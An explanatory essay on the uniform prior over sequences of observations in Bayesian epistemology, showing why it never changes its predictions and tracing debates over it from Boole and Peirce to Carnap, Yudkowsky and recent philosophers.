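# The uniform prior over sense inputs: why it is coherent, why it never learns, and whether it can be a default

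## Priors over sequences of observations

A uniform prior over sequences of observations assigns the same probability to every possible sequence of a given length. If each emerald in a series is either green or blue, ten greens in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024, the same as any other particular sequence of ten. This prior breaks no law of probability, and it looks like a natural way to represent knowing nothing. But after seeing a thousand green emeralds, a reasoner who adopts it will still put the chance that the next one is green at one half. Some defend it as the proper default for an ignorant reasoner, while others think it expresses a very strong opinion about the world.

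### Degrees of belief and conditioning

Bayesian epistemology studies belief as a matter of degree. Bayesians use a number to represent how strongly a reasoner believes a claim, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Probability in this sense describes the reasoner's confidence, not the share of green emeralds in the mine, though the reasoner may also have beliefs about that share. No number can be negative, the numbers for a full list of rival possibilities must add up to 1, and the number for any claim must equal the sum of the numbers for the possibilities in which the claim is true.

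When evidence comes in, the reasoner updates by conditioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* splits the procedure into simple moves. Set to zero every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scale up the survivors by a common factor until they add up to 1 again. Because the factor is common, a possibility that was twice as probable as another stays twice as probable, so long as both survive. In symbols, the probability of A after learning B is

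P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

provided that P(B) was above zero. A reasoner who obeys the axioms of probability and updates this way is coherent. The prior is the set of probabilities the reasoner starts with, before any of the observations in question.

Coherence alone settles very little about what to expect. Suppose someone has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Conditioning on this rules out every possibility in which one of the hundred had another colour, including some in which the next raven is black. Confidence that the next raven is black may rise, stay the same or even fall, depending on how the prior distributed probability among the possibilities. Because only some coherent priors lead a reasoner to generalise from the hundred, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the choice among them as a separate problem, the "problem of the priors".

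Two emeralds are enough to see it happen. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, lists the four possibilities in order of observation: GG, GB, BG and BB. The uniform prior gives each of them 1/4. Now the first emerald turns out green. BG and BB drop to zero, GG and GB remain with 1/4 each, and scaling up doubles both to 1/2. So the predictive probability of green, meaning the probability of the next observation given those made so far, is

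P(second green | first green) = P(GG) / (P(GG) + P(GB)) = (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2.

When each observation has two possible outcomes, the uniform prior gives each sequence of t observations the probability 2^−t. The probability that the first emerald is green is therefore 1/2, and seeing a green one leaves the probability for the second at 1/2. Neth points out that even after 99 green emeralds, the probability that the hundredth is green is still 1/2.

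A different prior on the same four possibilities assigns 1/3 each to GG and BB, and 1/6 each to GB and BG. Seeing a first green emerald now raises the probability that the second is green from 1/2 to (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3. The reasoner conditions in the same way in both cases, so the different result comes entirely from the prior.

The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour one of them. It gives the uniform prior when applied to the four sequences. It gives the second prior when applied to the three possible counts of green (none, one or two), if the 1/3 probability of one green is then split equally between GB and BG.

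### The policy for learning is already in the prior

Neth finds something "a bit alien" in this picture. A Bayesian begins with a complete set of conditional opinions, one for each thing she might see, rather than making up her mind after looking at the evidence. The evidence only determines which of those opinions applies.

The essay *Deconstructing Bayesian Inference* (2021) uses a tree to represent a prior over sequences of observations. It considers an agent that receives a stream of sensory data and tries to predict how the stream will continue; predictions about objects and events count as indirect predictions about the stream. The root of the tree holds the probability that the first observation is green. Two branches lead from the root, one for green and one for blue, and the node at the end of each holds the probability that the second observation is green, given the first. The tree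 keeps branching in this way. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the whole sequence, and dividing the probability of a longer sequence by that of its beginning gives back the probability at a node. The probability axioms don't constrain how the probabilities at different nodes relate to each other, so an agent can choose each one freely and still be coherent.

For ten observations, the tree has 1,023 nodes. A table of all sequences has 1,024 entries, but they must sum to 1, so only 1,023 can be chosen freely. The tree and the table hold the same information. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) states the general correspondence between rules for predicting the next outcome and probability measures over sequences. The correspondence requires every finite sequence to have positive probability, because conditioning on an event of probability zero leaves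 no probability to rescale.

In *Priors as Mathematical Objects* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who founded the forum LessWrong, shows how a prediction rule can be turned into a table of probabilities for whole sequences. His example is a short computer program that predicts balls drawn from an urn, red (R) or white (W). After r reds and w whites, it gives the next ball a probability of (r + 1)/(r + w + 2) of being red. For the sequence RWWRR, it gives the five draws probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 1/2, each based on the draws before it, so the whole sequence has probability 1/60, their product. Doing the same for every sequence of ten balls fills the table, and someone who had only the table could recover any prediction from it. For example, the probability of a red third ball after two whites is the sum of the entries that begin WWR divided by the sum of those that begin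 WW.

The table can also represent uncertainty about which rule to follow. A reasoner who thinks three rules are equally likely to suit the urn can average their three tables. The result is also a prior over sequences, and it already determines how the reasoner's trust will shift between the rules as observations come in.

### Three urns

Yudkowsky uses three beliefs about an urn of ten balls to show how much the choice of table matters. In each case, the reasoner draws three red balls without putting them back, then works out the probability that the fourth is red.

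In the first case the reasoner knows that the urn holds five red and five white balls. The balls can come out in 252 equally probable orders. Of these, 21 begin with three reds, and 6 of those 21 also have a red in fourth place. The probability of a fourth red after three reds is therefore 6/21, or 2/7. Each red ball drawn leaves fewer in the urn, so a run of reds makes the next red less likely.

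In the second case, someone picked a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and then made each ball red with that probability. The reasoner does not know the number, so they average over all its possible values. This gives a probability of 1/(n + 1) that the first n balls are all red, which is 1/4 for three reds and 1/5 for four. After three reds, the probability that the fourth ball is also red is the ratio of these, 4/5. A run of reds is evidence that the unknown number is high, so the reasoner raises the predicted probability of another red. The program that gave 1/60 for RWWRR was based on this belief.

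In the third case, a monkey tosses balls into the urn, and each is red with probability 1/4, independently of the others. The physicist E. T. Jaynes calls this the "binomial monkey prior" in a section of *Probability Theory* with that title. Three reds have probability (1/4)³ and four have (1/4)⁴. The ratio, 1/4, is the probability that the next ball is red after three reds, and it is the same as before the first draw. Listing all possible contents of the urn, conditioning on three reds and averaging over what remains gives the same answer.

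| Belief about the urn | Any one draw red, before drawing | First three red | First four red | Fourth red, after three reds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five red, five white | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/42 | 2/7 |
| Unknown chance, evenly spread | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Each ball red with known chance 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/64 | 1/256 | 1/4 |
| Each ball red with known chance 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/2 |

Before any draws, the priors in the top two rows both put the probability of red at one half for every ball. After three reds, one prior's probability that the next ball is red has fallen to 2/7, and the other's has risen to 4/5. This is why Yudkowsky insists that the opening estimate of 0.5 is not the prior. It is one sum taken from the table, and very different tables can give the same sum.

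The bottom row is the monkey again with an even chance of red. Every sequence of ten balls then has probability 1/1,024, so this row is the uniform prior. The row above it is far from uniform. Its chance of red is 1/4, so ten whites have a probability of about 5.6 per cent and ten reds less than one in a million. Neither prior allows learning, because in both cases the reasoner treats the chance as known and the draws as independent. *Inference about frequencies* (2024), a chapter of an online textbook, describes the matching case of an agent who already knows the frequencies in a whole population and so gains nothing from samples when predicting new members. With the five-and-five urn, earlier draws do change the prediction for the next ball, but only because each draw removes a ball.

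### Two senses in which a prior does not update

When people say the uniform prior "does not update", they can mean two things. One of them is true of every prior over sequences. The table of 1,024 numbers describes the reasoner's opinions before the first draw, and no draw changes what those opinions were. This is true of all four rows above, including the one that takes the reasoner from 1/2 to 4/5. The reasoner learns by reading conditional probabilities off the unchanged table.

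Many writers nonetheless speak of "updating the prior", and this is legitimate. They condition on the first observation, call the result the new prior, and condition that on the second observation. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post asked which of the two ways of speaking is right, and guessed that they are mathematically the same. They are, provided the reasoner never makes an error in updating. The philosopher Christopher Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* compares the step-by-step rule with one that always conditions a fixed starting function, the "ur-prior", on the reasoner's total current evidence. If the reasoner botches an update on Monday, the step-by-step rule carries the error into Tuesday, whereas going back to the ur-prior removes it.

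In the other sense, which is much stronger and applies only to some priors, the predictive probabilities stay fixed as well. After seeing three red balls, or three hundred, the reasoner has the same expectations about the next ball as he had at the start. The uniform prior is puzzling because its probabilities stay fixed in this stronger sense.

Even then, conditioning can change the reasoner's opinions about the urn as a whole considerably. Before the first draw from the monkey's urn, where each ball has a 1/4 chance of being red, the reasoner expects 2.5 of the ten balls to be red. After drawing three reds, he expects 4.75, which is the three already drawn plus a quarter of the remaining seven. The entire change comes from the drawn balls, and he still gives each remaining ball a 1/4 chance of being red.

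### Flat over frequencies or flat over sequences

Calling a prior "uniform" can cause confusion unless we say what it is uniform over. Yudkowsky had written that a reasoner who starts from a maximum-entropy prior never learns anything. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so over a finite list, the maximum-entropy prior gives every item an equal share. In a LessWrong thread from badger (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Inductive Bias*, the user Oscar_Cunningham objected that the maximum-entropy prior here is surely the uniform one, and that it "certainly does change when you update". Another user suggested that Oscar_Cunningham meant equal weight on the values of an unknown parameter, such as the chance of red, while Yudkowsky meant equal weight on the outcomes of the draws.

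Both were right about their own prior. The first, usually called the Laplacean prior after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, spreads belief evenly over the unknown chance of red. This makes every number of reds equally probable, at 1/(N + 1) each for N balls, as the notes on Jaynes's book in *Elementary parameter estimation* show. For ten balls, each count from none to ten has a probability of 1/11. Only one sequence has ten reds, so it gets the whole 1/11, while the 252 sequences with five reds share the same amount equally. An unbroken run of red is therefore 252 times as probable as any given sequence with five reds, and this difference lets a reasoner learn from runs. The uniform prior gives runs no such advantage, because it makes all sequences equally probable. The probability of a count then depends on how many sequences produce it, so five reds has a probability of about 25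 per cent and ten reds about 0.1 per cent.

The uniform prior over sequences is easy to confuse with the Laplacean prior, which spreads probability evenly over the possible chances of drawing red. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post, explaining the urns to another, gave the probability of five straight reds under the Laplacean prior as 0.031. The correct figure is 1/6, and 0.031 is approximately 1/32, the probability under the uniform prior.

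Statisticians often reserve the word "prior" for the distribution over an unknown parameter and call the whole distribution over sequences a model, as another commenter told Yudkowsky. Someone trained that way takes "uniform prior" to mean a uniform distribution over the parameter, which does learn from observations.

Another objection in the 2011 thread came from a user called Schlega, who wrote that ten reds in a row would surely shift belief away from "the draws are unrelated" and towards "red comes up more than 99 times in 100". They would if the reasoner had given the second hypothesis some weight at the outset, but then the prior would not be uniform. Suppose the weight is one in a thousand, on a chance of red of exactly 0.99. A run of eleven reds then has a probability of at least about 0.0009, nearly double the 1 in 2,048 that the uniform prior gives it. However small the weight,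 a long enough run of reds will be more probable than the uniform prior makes it, so a reasoner who holds all sequences of any given length equally probable has given that hypothesis no weight.

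## Why no observation changes its predictions

The calculation for two emeralds works for any number. A history of n emeralds, each green or blue, has probability 2^−n. A particular history followed by a green emerald is itself one of the 2^(n+1) histories that are one emerald longer, so its probability is 2^−(n+1). Dividing one by the other gives the predictive probability:

P(next green | history) = 2^−(n+1) / 2^−n = 1/2.

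The calculation uses only the length of the history, not its colours, and the length cancels out. Neth credits the logician George Boole with first noticing this, in 1854. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), Huemer gives the same derivation for an unknown physical process with two outcomes, and compares the reasoner to someone flipping a coin she knows to be fair. After fifty heads in a row, her probability for heads on the next flip is still one half.

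Huemer uses this equality to define inductive scepticism, on which an unbroken run of one outcome does not change the probability of that outcome next time. It is also coherent to be an inductivist, for whom the run raises that probability, or a counter-inductivist, for whom the run lowers it, as in Russian roulette, where each harmless pull of the trigger makes the next one more dangerous.

The same proof works for k colours. There are k^n histories of length n, each with probability k^−n. Each can be extended by one emerald in k ways, and each extended history has probability k^−(n+1). The probability that the next emerald has a given colour is therefore k^−(n+1) / k^−n, or 1/k. If emeralds can be green, blue or red, a history of two has probability 1/9 and a history of three has probability 1/27, so each colour has probability 1/3 for the third emerald, whatever the first two were.

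The prediction is also the same if the reasoner doesn't remember the exact order. Suppose she knows only that 99 of the first 100 emeralds were green. A hundred histories fit that description, with a total probability of 100/2^100. Adding a green emerald to each gives a hundred longer histories with a total probability of 100/2^101, and the ratio is again 1/2. The same cancellation works for any fact about the emeralds already observed and any prediction about later ones, so the probability that the next ten are all green is 1 in 1,024 whatever she has observed.

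The proof covers only observations of individual emeralds. Information that links observed emeralds to unobserved ones can change the reasoner's predictions. If she learns for certain that 90 of the 100 emeralds in a box are green, she eliminates every sequence with a different count, and her probability that the first one drawn is green becomes 9/10. After that, each green emerald she draws makes the next slightly less likely to be green, because a smaller share of the remaining emeralds is green.

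### The only prior that always predicts 1/k

The proof also runs backwards: a prior that predicts 1/k after every history has to be the uniform one. This follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the predictions along a path of the tree:

P(x1, x2, …, xn) = P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × … × P(xn | x1, …, xn−1).

If every factor on the right is 1/k, the product is k^−n for every history of length n, which is the uniform prior. So a reasoner who would give green probability 1/2 after anything she might see has the uniform prior, even if she has never thought about sequences.

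A reasoner who assigns probabilities other than 1/k can also fail to learn, as in the example of the monkey that tosses red balls with a known chance of 1/4. Someone who is sure that each emerald has a 0.9 chance of being green, independently of the others, will predict green with probability 0.9 even after seeing 99 blue ones. The chance she is sure of may also vary with position, say 0.9 for odd-numbered emeralds and 0.2 for even-numbered ones. Her predictions then vary along the series, but no observation changes them.

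By the chain rule, a prior's probability for a sequence of colours is the product of its predictions for each position given the history. If the history never affects the next prediction, each factor depends only on the position and the colour there, so the prior is a product of fixed chances. A prior that never learns must therefore treat the observations as independent. The uniform prior does this and also gives every colour an equal chance, but a prior can fail to learn without equal chances. At the other extreme, Neth describes a dogmatist who is certain that every emerald is green. He also treats the emeralds as independent, with a chance of 1 that each is green, and he couldn't condition on seeing a blue one because he gave it probability 0.

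Salmon's *Confirmation and Relevance* treats independence as a kind of irrelevance, where one claim is independent of another if learning the second leaves the probability of the first unchanged. Rudolf Carnap, who tried to build a logic of induction in the mid-twentieth century, rejected the uniform prior, which he wrote as c† and associated with Wittgenstein. As Salmon reports the objection, c† rules out "learning from experience" because it lacks the right relations of relevance between observations.

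### What does change

Although the predictions stay fixed, other probabilities change enormously. A series of 100 emeralds, each green or blue, has 2^100 possible sequences, about 1.27 × 10^30. A first green emerald eliminates the half that begin with blue, and each later green one eliminates half of those left. A blue emerald would eliminate just as many. After 99 greens, two sequences remain, one ending in green and the other in blue, each with probability 1/2. The probability that all 100 are green has doubled 99 times, from 2^−100 to 1/2.

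The table compares this with the Laplacean prior, which makes every count of greens from 0 to 100 equally probable.

| Greens seen, no blues | All 100 green (uniform) | Next green (uniform) | All 100 green (Laplacean) | Next green (Laplacean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9 × 10^−31 | 1/2 | 0.010 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 8.1 × 10^−28 | 1/2 | 0.109 | 0.917 |
| 50 | 8.9 × 10^−16 | 1/2 | 0.505 | 0.981 |
| 90 | 0.00098 | 1/2 | 0.901 | 0.989 |
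| 99 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

Under the uniform prior, the probability that all 100 emeralds are green is the probability that the first 99 are green, 2^−99, times the probability that the hundredth is green, 1/2. Seeing that the first 99 are green raises the first factor to 1 and leaves the second at 1/2, so the whole increase comes from emeralds the reasoner has already seen. The probability that the first 99 are green and the last is blue rises by the same factor, 2^99.

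Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* gives an example of how little observations support a generalization when most of a population is still unseen. There are 1,000 ravens, and the first 100 observed are all black. If every distribution of black and white that fits those observations is equally probable, the probability that all 1,000 are black is 2^−900, or about 1.2 × 10^−271. This is 2^100 times its initial value, but the reasoner still expects half of the other 900 to be white.

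Such cases are possible because evidence can raise the probability of a claim without raising the probability of everything that follows from it, as Salmon points out, crediting Carnap. In the emerald case, "all 100 are green" has become more probable, but "the hundredth is green", which follows from it, has not. Gemes builds on this in *Carnap-Confirmation, Content-Cutting, & Real Confirmation*, where he says that evidence "content-cuts" a hypothesis when it settles part of what the hypothesis claims, but "really confirms" it only if it raises the probability of every part. In his example, seeing that a raven called Abe is black raises the probability that Abe is black and all other ravens are pink, but nobody would take it as a reason to expect pink ravens.

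The definition must restrict what counts as a part of a hypothesis. If every logical consequence counted, evidence short of proof could never really confirm a hypothesis, because it would always lower the probability of one consequence, "either the hypothesis is true or the evidence is false". Gemes therefore excludes a consequence if the hypothesis has a stronger one that uses only the same basic claims. For example, the hypothesis that two emeralds are both green implies "the first is green or the second is not", but this isn't a part of it, because the hypothesis also implies the stronger claim "the first is green". With parts defined this way, observation under the uniform prior can content-cut "all 100 are green" but can never really confirm it. Gemes accepts that a sceptic may hold that no generalisation ever gets real confirmation, and he doesn't offer his definition as an answer to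 the sceptic.

Karl Popper and David Miller argued in 1983 that no prior does better than the uniform one. Earman and Salmon set out the argument in *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*. Let H be "all 100 are green" and E be "the first 99 are green". H is logically equivalent to the conjunction of "H or E" and "H or not E". E guarantees the first, so Popper and Miller take the second to be the part of H that goes beyond the evidence. But unless E makes H certain, E lowers the probability of "H or not E". In the emerald case, it falls from almost 1 to 1/2 under the uniform prior, and from about 0.9999 to 0.990 under the Laplacean prior. On this division of H, both reasoners therefore have evidence against the part that goes beyond E, and they no longer differ in that respect.

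The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that "H or not E" is the wrong part of H to consider. Intuitively, only the claim about the hundredth emerald goes beyond the first 99. The probability of that claim stays at 1/2 under the uniform prior and rises from 1/2 to 100/101 under the Laplacean. Jeffrey's division is better here because the reasoner wants to know the colour of the hundredth emerald. "H or not E" was nearly certain at the start only because 99 greens in a row seemed so unlikely, and its probability fell because the run happened.

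### Why the evidence never counts against it

Measured by log loss, a long run of greens surprises a reasoner with the uniform prior no more than any other sequence of the same length. Log loss is a penalty for predictions, measured in bits and equal to minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened. She always predicts green with probability 1/2, so she loses exactly 1 bit on every emerald. Over a hundred emeralds she loses 100 bits, whether they are all green, alternate between green and blue, or show no pattern. She expected that loss, and by her own probabilities no other forecasts would do better on average.

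Some other priors that never learn lack this stability. The reasoner who is sure that each emerald has a 0.9 chance of being green expects to lose about 0.47 bits per emerald. She loses 3.3 bits on each blue one, so during a run of blues her loss per emerald is seven times what she expected. She won't change her predictions either, even though her record will look terrible by her own standards. The uniform prior gets the same score in every possible world, so the score gives no evidence about which world the reasoner is in.

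The predictions also stay the same because observation never makes one surviving sequence more probable than another. If the prior gave even a very small weight to a process biased towards green, that process would come to dominate after a long run of greens. The uniform prior gives such a process no weight, so no alternative gains weight from the observations.

We can describe the uniform prior so that it contains laws about emeralds. Suppose a list assigns a colour, green or blue, to each of 100 emeralds, and each emerald independently has a 0.99 chance of matching its entry. There are 2^100 possible lists, and a reasoner who gives them all equal weight has the uniform prior over sequences of 100 colours. After she sees 99 green emeralds, the weight on the all-green list has risen from 2^−100 to about 0.18. But the list with 99 greens followed by a blue has risen to exactly the same weight.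 Every list has the same weight as the one that differs from it only in the last entry, so the probability that the hundredth emerald is green is still 1/2.

Neth describes this symmetry using "grue", a colour word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In a series of 100, an emerald is grue if it is one of the first 99 and green, or if it is the hundredth and blue. If the first 99 emeralds are green, they are also all grue. Projecting green then means expecting the hundredth to be green, while projecting grue means expecting it to be blue. Under the uniform prior, swapping green and blue in the last position turns each sequence into an equally probable one, so the prior gives both predictions the same probability. Neth calls this prior the "Hume point", after David Hume's scepticism about induction.

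Under the uniform prior, the probability that every emerald in an endless series is green is zero, because 2^−n eventually drops below any positive number. Popper thought that every universal law has probability zero in an infinite universe. Earman and Salmon point out that this follows if the instances are independent and each has the same probability, short of 1. Even a 0.999 chance of green for each emerald would then give "all emeralds are green" probability zero. An inductivist will reject independence. Popper replied that rejecting it means assuming something like a causal connection between the instances, but Earman and Salmon call that a red herring, and the urn example supports them. If someone fills an urn using an unknown chance of red, one red ball is evidence that the next will be red, though neither ball affects the other.

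### Checking the model from outside

Suppose the hundredth emerald is blue, making 99 greens in 100. A statistician would reject the fair-coin model, under which the number of greens in 100 has an average of 50 and a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 5. The statistician might decide in advance to reject the model if the count falls outside the range 40 to 60, which happens about 3.5 per cent of the time when the model is true. A count of 99 is almost ten standard deviations above the average. Only 101 of the 2^100 possible sequences have 99 or more greens, so the model gives such a result a probability of about 8 × 10^−29.

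The reasoner with the uniform prior can do the same arithmetic, and she will agree that so high a count was extremely improbable. But she will add that the sequence she saw was exactly as probable as any other, and that every sequence belongs to some tiny class. For example, exactly 101 sequences match a given patternless sequence in at least 99 places, so that class is just as improbable as "99 or more greens". The statistician can answer that he chose the count of greens before looking, and did so because a process biased towards green is a real possibility and would produce extreme counts. His answer is good, but it relies on an alternative to which the reasoner has given no weight.

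Rejecting a model is different from giving it a low probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* explains that classical statisticians regard estimation as a decision strategy, not a kind of inductive inference. The frequency in a sample lies within two standard deviations of the frequency in the population in about 95 per cent of samples, so someone who always assumes that it does will be right about 95 per cent of the time. The test of the fair-coin model is similarly a rule for when to drop a model, and it is justified by how rarely it drops a true one.

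The reasoner can accept the 95 per cent figure and still not change her predictions. Suppose the 100 emeralds are a random sample from 10,000. She agrees that most samples of 100 would resemble the 10,000, whatever the 10,000 are like, but she concludes that this sample is an exception. She expects 4,950 greens among the 9,900 emeralds she hasn't seen, because she was almost certain from the start that about half of any long series would be green.

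If she only conditions, she cannot follow the statistician. After 100 observations, the remaining sequences all begin with those observations. They were equally probable before conditioning, so they still are, and as many of them continue with green as with blue. To raise the probability of green above 1/2, she would have to replace the prior, which conditioning cannot do.

She could plan the check in advance, for example by deciding to predict 1/2 for each of the first 100 emeralds and then, if more than 60 are green, switch to the rule in Yudkowsky's urn program. After 99 greens in 100, that rule gives the next emerald a probability of 100/102, or about 0.98, of being green. Each particular sequence with 99 greens has probability 2^−100, so her plan assigns about 0.98 × 2^−100 to that sequence followed by a green and 0.02 × 2^−100 to it followed by a blue. The uniform prior assigns 0.5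 × 2^−100 to both. Her plan is therefore a different prior that matches the uniform prior for the first 100 emeralds and departs from it at the next, so if she intends from the outset to run the check, she doesn't have the uniform prior over longer sequences. She could instead start with the uniform prior and drop it after seeing many greens, but then she would no longer be updating by conditioning.

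## The view that it is the right default for an ignorant reasoner

A defender of the uniform prior can accept that after a thousand green emeralds her probability for green will still be one half, and she thinks one half is correct. Before the first emerald she had no reason to expect any sequence of colours more than another, so equal probabilities seemed to be the only honest choice. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past cases give us no reason to expect anything of future ones. If he was right, the thousand green emeralds give her no reason to favour green for the next one.

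### Indifference and Hume

Huemer wants to defeat the inductive sceptic, but in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* he gives a good short defence of the principle of indifference, which the sceptic relies on. Suppose that the probability of a claim measures how much reason someone has to believe it, and that she has no reason to prefer A to B. If she had more reason to believe one of them, she would have a reason to prefer it. So she has equal reason to believe each, and their probabilities are equal. Huemer thinks the principle, understood this way, is close to being true by definition.

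The principle needs a list of alternatives, and some lists are clearly bad. Huemer imagines having an unknown playing card in his pocket. There are 52 cards, so the four of clubs gets a probability of 1/52. A perverse reasoner might instead divide the possibilities into "a three", "a four" and "anything else", and give each 1/3. Splitting the fours equally into clubs and other suits would then give the four of clubs 1/6. Huemer finds this division much less natural than the division into cards. He doesn't find the division into sequences artificial at all, but he thinks the division into frequencies is natural too.

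Hume's argument explains why the defender thinks she has no reason to favour a sequence of one colour over a mixed one. After 99 green emeralds, logic allows the hundredth to be green or blue. The past success of predictions that such a pattern will continue supports the next one only if past success is a guide to future success, which is what she was trying to establish. Howson (2000), in *Hume's Problem*, defends the argument as correct. In his view, Hume discovered that a sound inductive inference needs, besides data, at least one assumption that gives some of the possibilities consistent with the data more weight than others. A reasoner who assigns weights to the sequences but refuses to make any such assumption ends up with the uniform prior.

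Howson doesn't recommend the uniform prior, though. He says that Hume's argument gives us no reason to think we are misguided in relying on science. It shows only that no sound reasoning leads from observation alone to our scientific knowledge. Once scientists add the initial plausibility judgements they habitually make, their inductive inferences are sound. So Hume's argument can remove a reason for unequal weights, but the defender still needs the principle of indifference to justify equal ones.

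### From Boole to Carnap

Huemer lists Charles Sanders Peirce, Ludwig Wittgenstein and John Maynard Keynes as philosophers who endorsed the sceptic's distribution. He overstates at least Peirce's support for it.

George Boole, writing before any of them, noticed in 1854 that the uniform prior never learns. That observation doesn't amount to recommending the prior, and Neth doesn't describe him as an advocate.

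In 1878 Peirce, in *The Probability of Induction*, attacked the rule usually credited to Laplace. Under this rule, a stranger to the sea who has seen the tide rise m times should give another rise the probability (m + 1)/(m + 2). To derive it, one imagines a set of urns, one for each proportion of white balls, and treats the urns as equally probable. Peirce thought it absurd to treat alternatives as equally probable merely because we know nothing about them, since we can list them in many ways and get different answers. But he added that if any list did make the possibilities of nature equally probable, it would not be Laplace's.

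In Peirce's alternative, someone fills each urn by taking a fixed number of balls at random from a huge granary of well-mixed black and white balls. For a granary where one ball in three is white and urns that hold four balls, Peirce writes out a table of 81 equally probable cases. If the first two balls are white, nine cases remain, and the third ball is white in three of them. If the first two are black, 36 cases remain, and the third is white in twelve. The probability of a white third ball is 1/3 either way. If the granary holds equal numbers of black and white balls, the table has 16 equally probable cases, one for each arrangement of four balls, which gives the uniform prior.

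Peirce concluded that if we make every arrangement of nature equally probable, reasoning from past to future becomes "absolutely worthless". We would be assuming that nature is "a pure chaos". He took this to refute any attempt to assign probabilities to arrangements of nature, which he thought would make sense only if universes were "as plenty as blackberries" and we could draw a sample from a bag of them. So he held that the principle of indifference would lead to the uniform prior if it applied to nature, but in this paper he used that result to argue that the principle doesn't apply.

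Wittgenstein is a more plausible endorser. In the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, he describes the world by listing elementary propositions and saying which are true. Proposition 5.15 defines the probability that one proposition gives another as the number of combinations of truth and falsehood in which both are true, divided by the number in which the first is true. Applied to emeralds, this definition gives the same answers as the uniform prior. Wittgenstein offered it as his own, but according to Carnap's *On Inductive Logic* (1945), he indicated it only briefly and did not examine its consequences.

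It is less clear whether Keynes held this view. Huemer cites two pages of *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) as an endorsement. But Carnap praises Keynes for showing that people had stretched the principle of indifference until it gave absurd results, and names him as one of those who proposed axiom systems and were "cautious enough not to accept that principle". Both could be right, since a writer can say which alternatives the principle would treat as equal without making it an axiom. But Carnap's description makes it unlikely that Keynes championed the uniform prior as a general default.

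Carnap seriously considered the assignment before rejecting it. He worked with artificial languages that name a number of individuals and a few properties. A "state-description" specifies which of the properties each individual has. For a series of emeralds that are each green or blue, it is a sequence of colours. A "structure-description" gives only the number of individuals of each kind. Carnap's preferred measure, c*, gives equal weight to each structure-description, and with two colours it is the Laplacean prior. The measure he rejected gives equal weight to each state-description.

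Carnap admits that the rival measure looks no less plausible at first glance and is even simpler to define. Before any experience, there seems to be no reason to think one state-description less probable than another. He then calculates the probability that the last of 101 individuals has a property, and gets 1/2 whether a hundred, fifty or none of the others have it. He concludes that adopting this measure would mean adopting the principle of never letting past experience influence our expectations.

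Carnap's own account of probability seems to favour the measure he rejected. *Carnap's Thought on Inductive Logic* (Kaneko 2012) traces the account to the *Tractatus*. For Carnap, evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that the hypothesis holds in the possibilities the evidence leaves open. The obvious way to measure that extent is to count the possibilities, as Wittgenstein did. To allow learning from experience, Carnap had to give some possibilities more weight than others. He acknowledged in 1945 that nothing in the definition of c* justified this choice, and that only its consequences could.

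It is hard to say who first held that the uniform prior is the right default. Boole and Peirce saw what follows from the prior, but Peirce used that result against his opponents, and Wittgenstein adopted the prior without asking what it would mean for prediction.

The proposal can apply to an agent's sense inputs as well as to emeralds or elementary propositions. Suppose an agent's only sensor is a camera with eight pixels, each black or white. There are 256 possible frames, and 256^n possible histories of n frames. If all histories of a given length are equally probable, each possible next frame has probability 1/256, even after a thousand identical frames. Kaneko points out that Wittgenstein's possibilities were supposed to be absolute, while Carnap's depend on a language that we are free to design. The sense-input version appeals to the defender because the camera determines the possible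 inputs, without a theory of what the world ultimately contains or a choice of vocabulary.

### Invariance under relabelling

A mathematical argument also supports the uniform prior. Suppose we number the 1,024 sequences of ten colours. If the reasoner has no reason to distinguish between the sequences, the probability she gives to each number shouldn't change when we shuffle the numbers. But if two sequences had different probabilities, swapping their numbers would change the probability of each number. So all 1,024 probabilities must be equal, and since they add up to 1, each is 1/1,024. The same proof works for any finite list.

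The uniform prior, Neth's "Hume point", therefore favours neither "green" nor any artificial predicate, such as "grue", that someone might define in its place. Neth also considers priors for which the order of the observations makes no difference, whether we describe the emeralds as green and blue or in terms of grue, but this condition isn't enough to single out the uniform prior. For two emeralds, it requires only that GB and BG have equal probability, and that GG and BB do. The Laplacean prior, which does learn from observations, meets both requirements, since it assigns 1/3 each to GG and BB and 1/6 each to GB and BG.

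The defender needs the stronger requirement that swapping the words "green" and "blue" for any chosen emeralds leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two emeralds, swapping the words for the second only turns GG into GB and BG into BB, so GG must be as probable as GB, and BG as probable as BB. Swapping them for the first only makes GG as probable as BG, so all four sequences are equally probable. For ten emeralds, there are 1,024 ways to choose the positions at which to swap the words. These are enough to make every sequence equally probable, because we can turn any sequence into any other by swapping the words wherever the two differ, so the defender doesn't need the astronomical number of other ways to shuffle the sequences.

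Carnap accepted a weaker requirement, that logic should not discriminate between individuals, so it makes no difference which emerald comes first and which comes tenth. Reordering ten emeralds never changes how many are green, so this requirement cannot force the all-green sequence to have the same probability as a sequence with five greens. Carnap saw good, even compelling, reasons for treating individuals alike. But he thought modern critics could no longer extend this equal treatment to structure-descriptions, because they differ conspicuously in their logical features. He knew that this also counted against a simple argument from indifference for c*.

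Carnap's observation about logical features also causes trouble for the defender. In the all-green sequence, every emerald has the same colour. A reasoner who understands "green" knows this before she looks at any emerald, so she can tell the sequence apart from a mixed one. Exchanging the colour words at a single position discards that information. The defender can answer that the information is no reason to expect one sequence more than the other. That may be right, but the defender's support for it is Hume's argument again. The proof shows that the uniform prior is the only one that ignores every difference between sequences, but the defender must still show that a reasoner ought to ignore them all.

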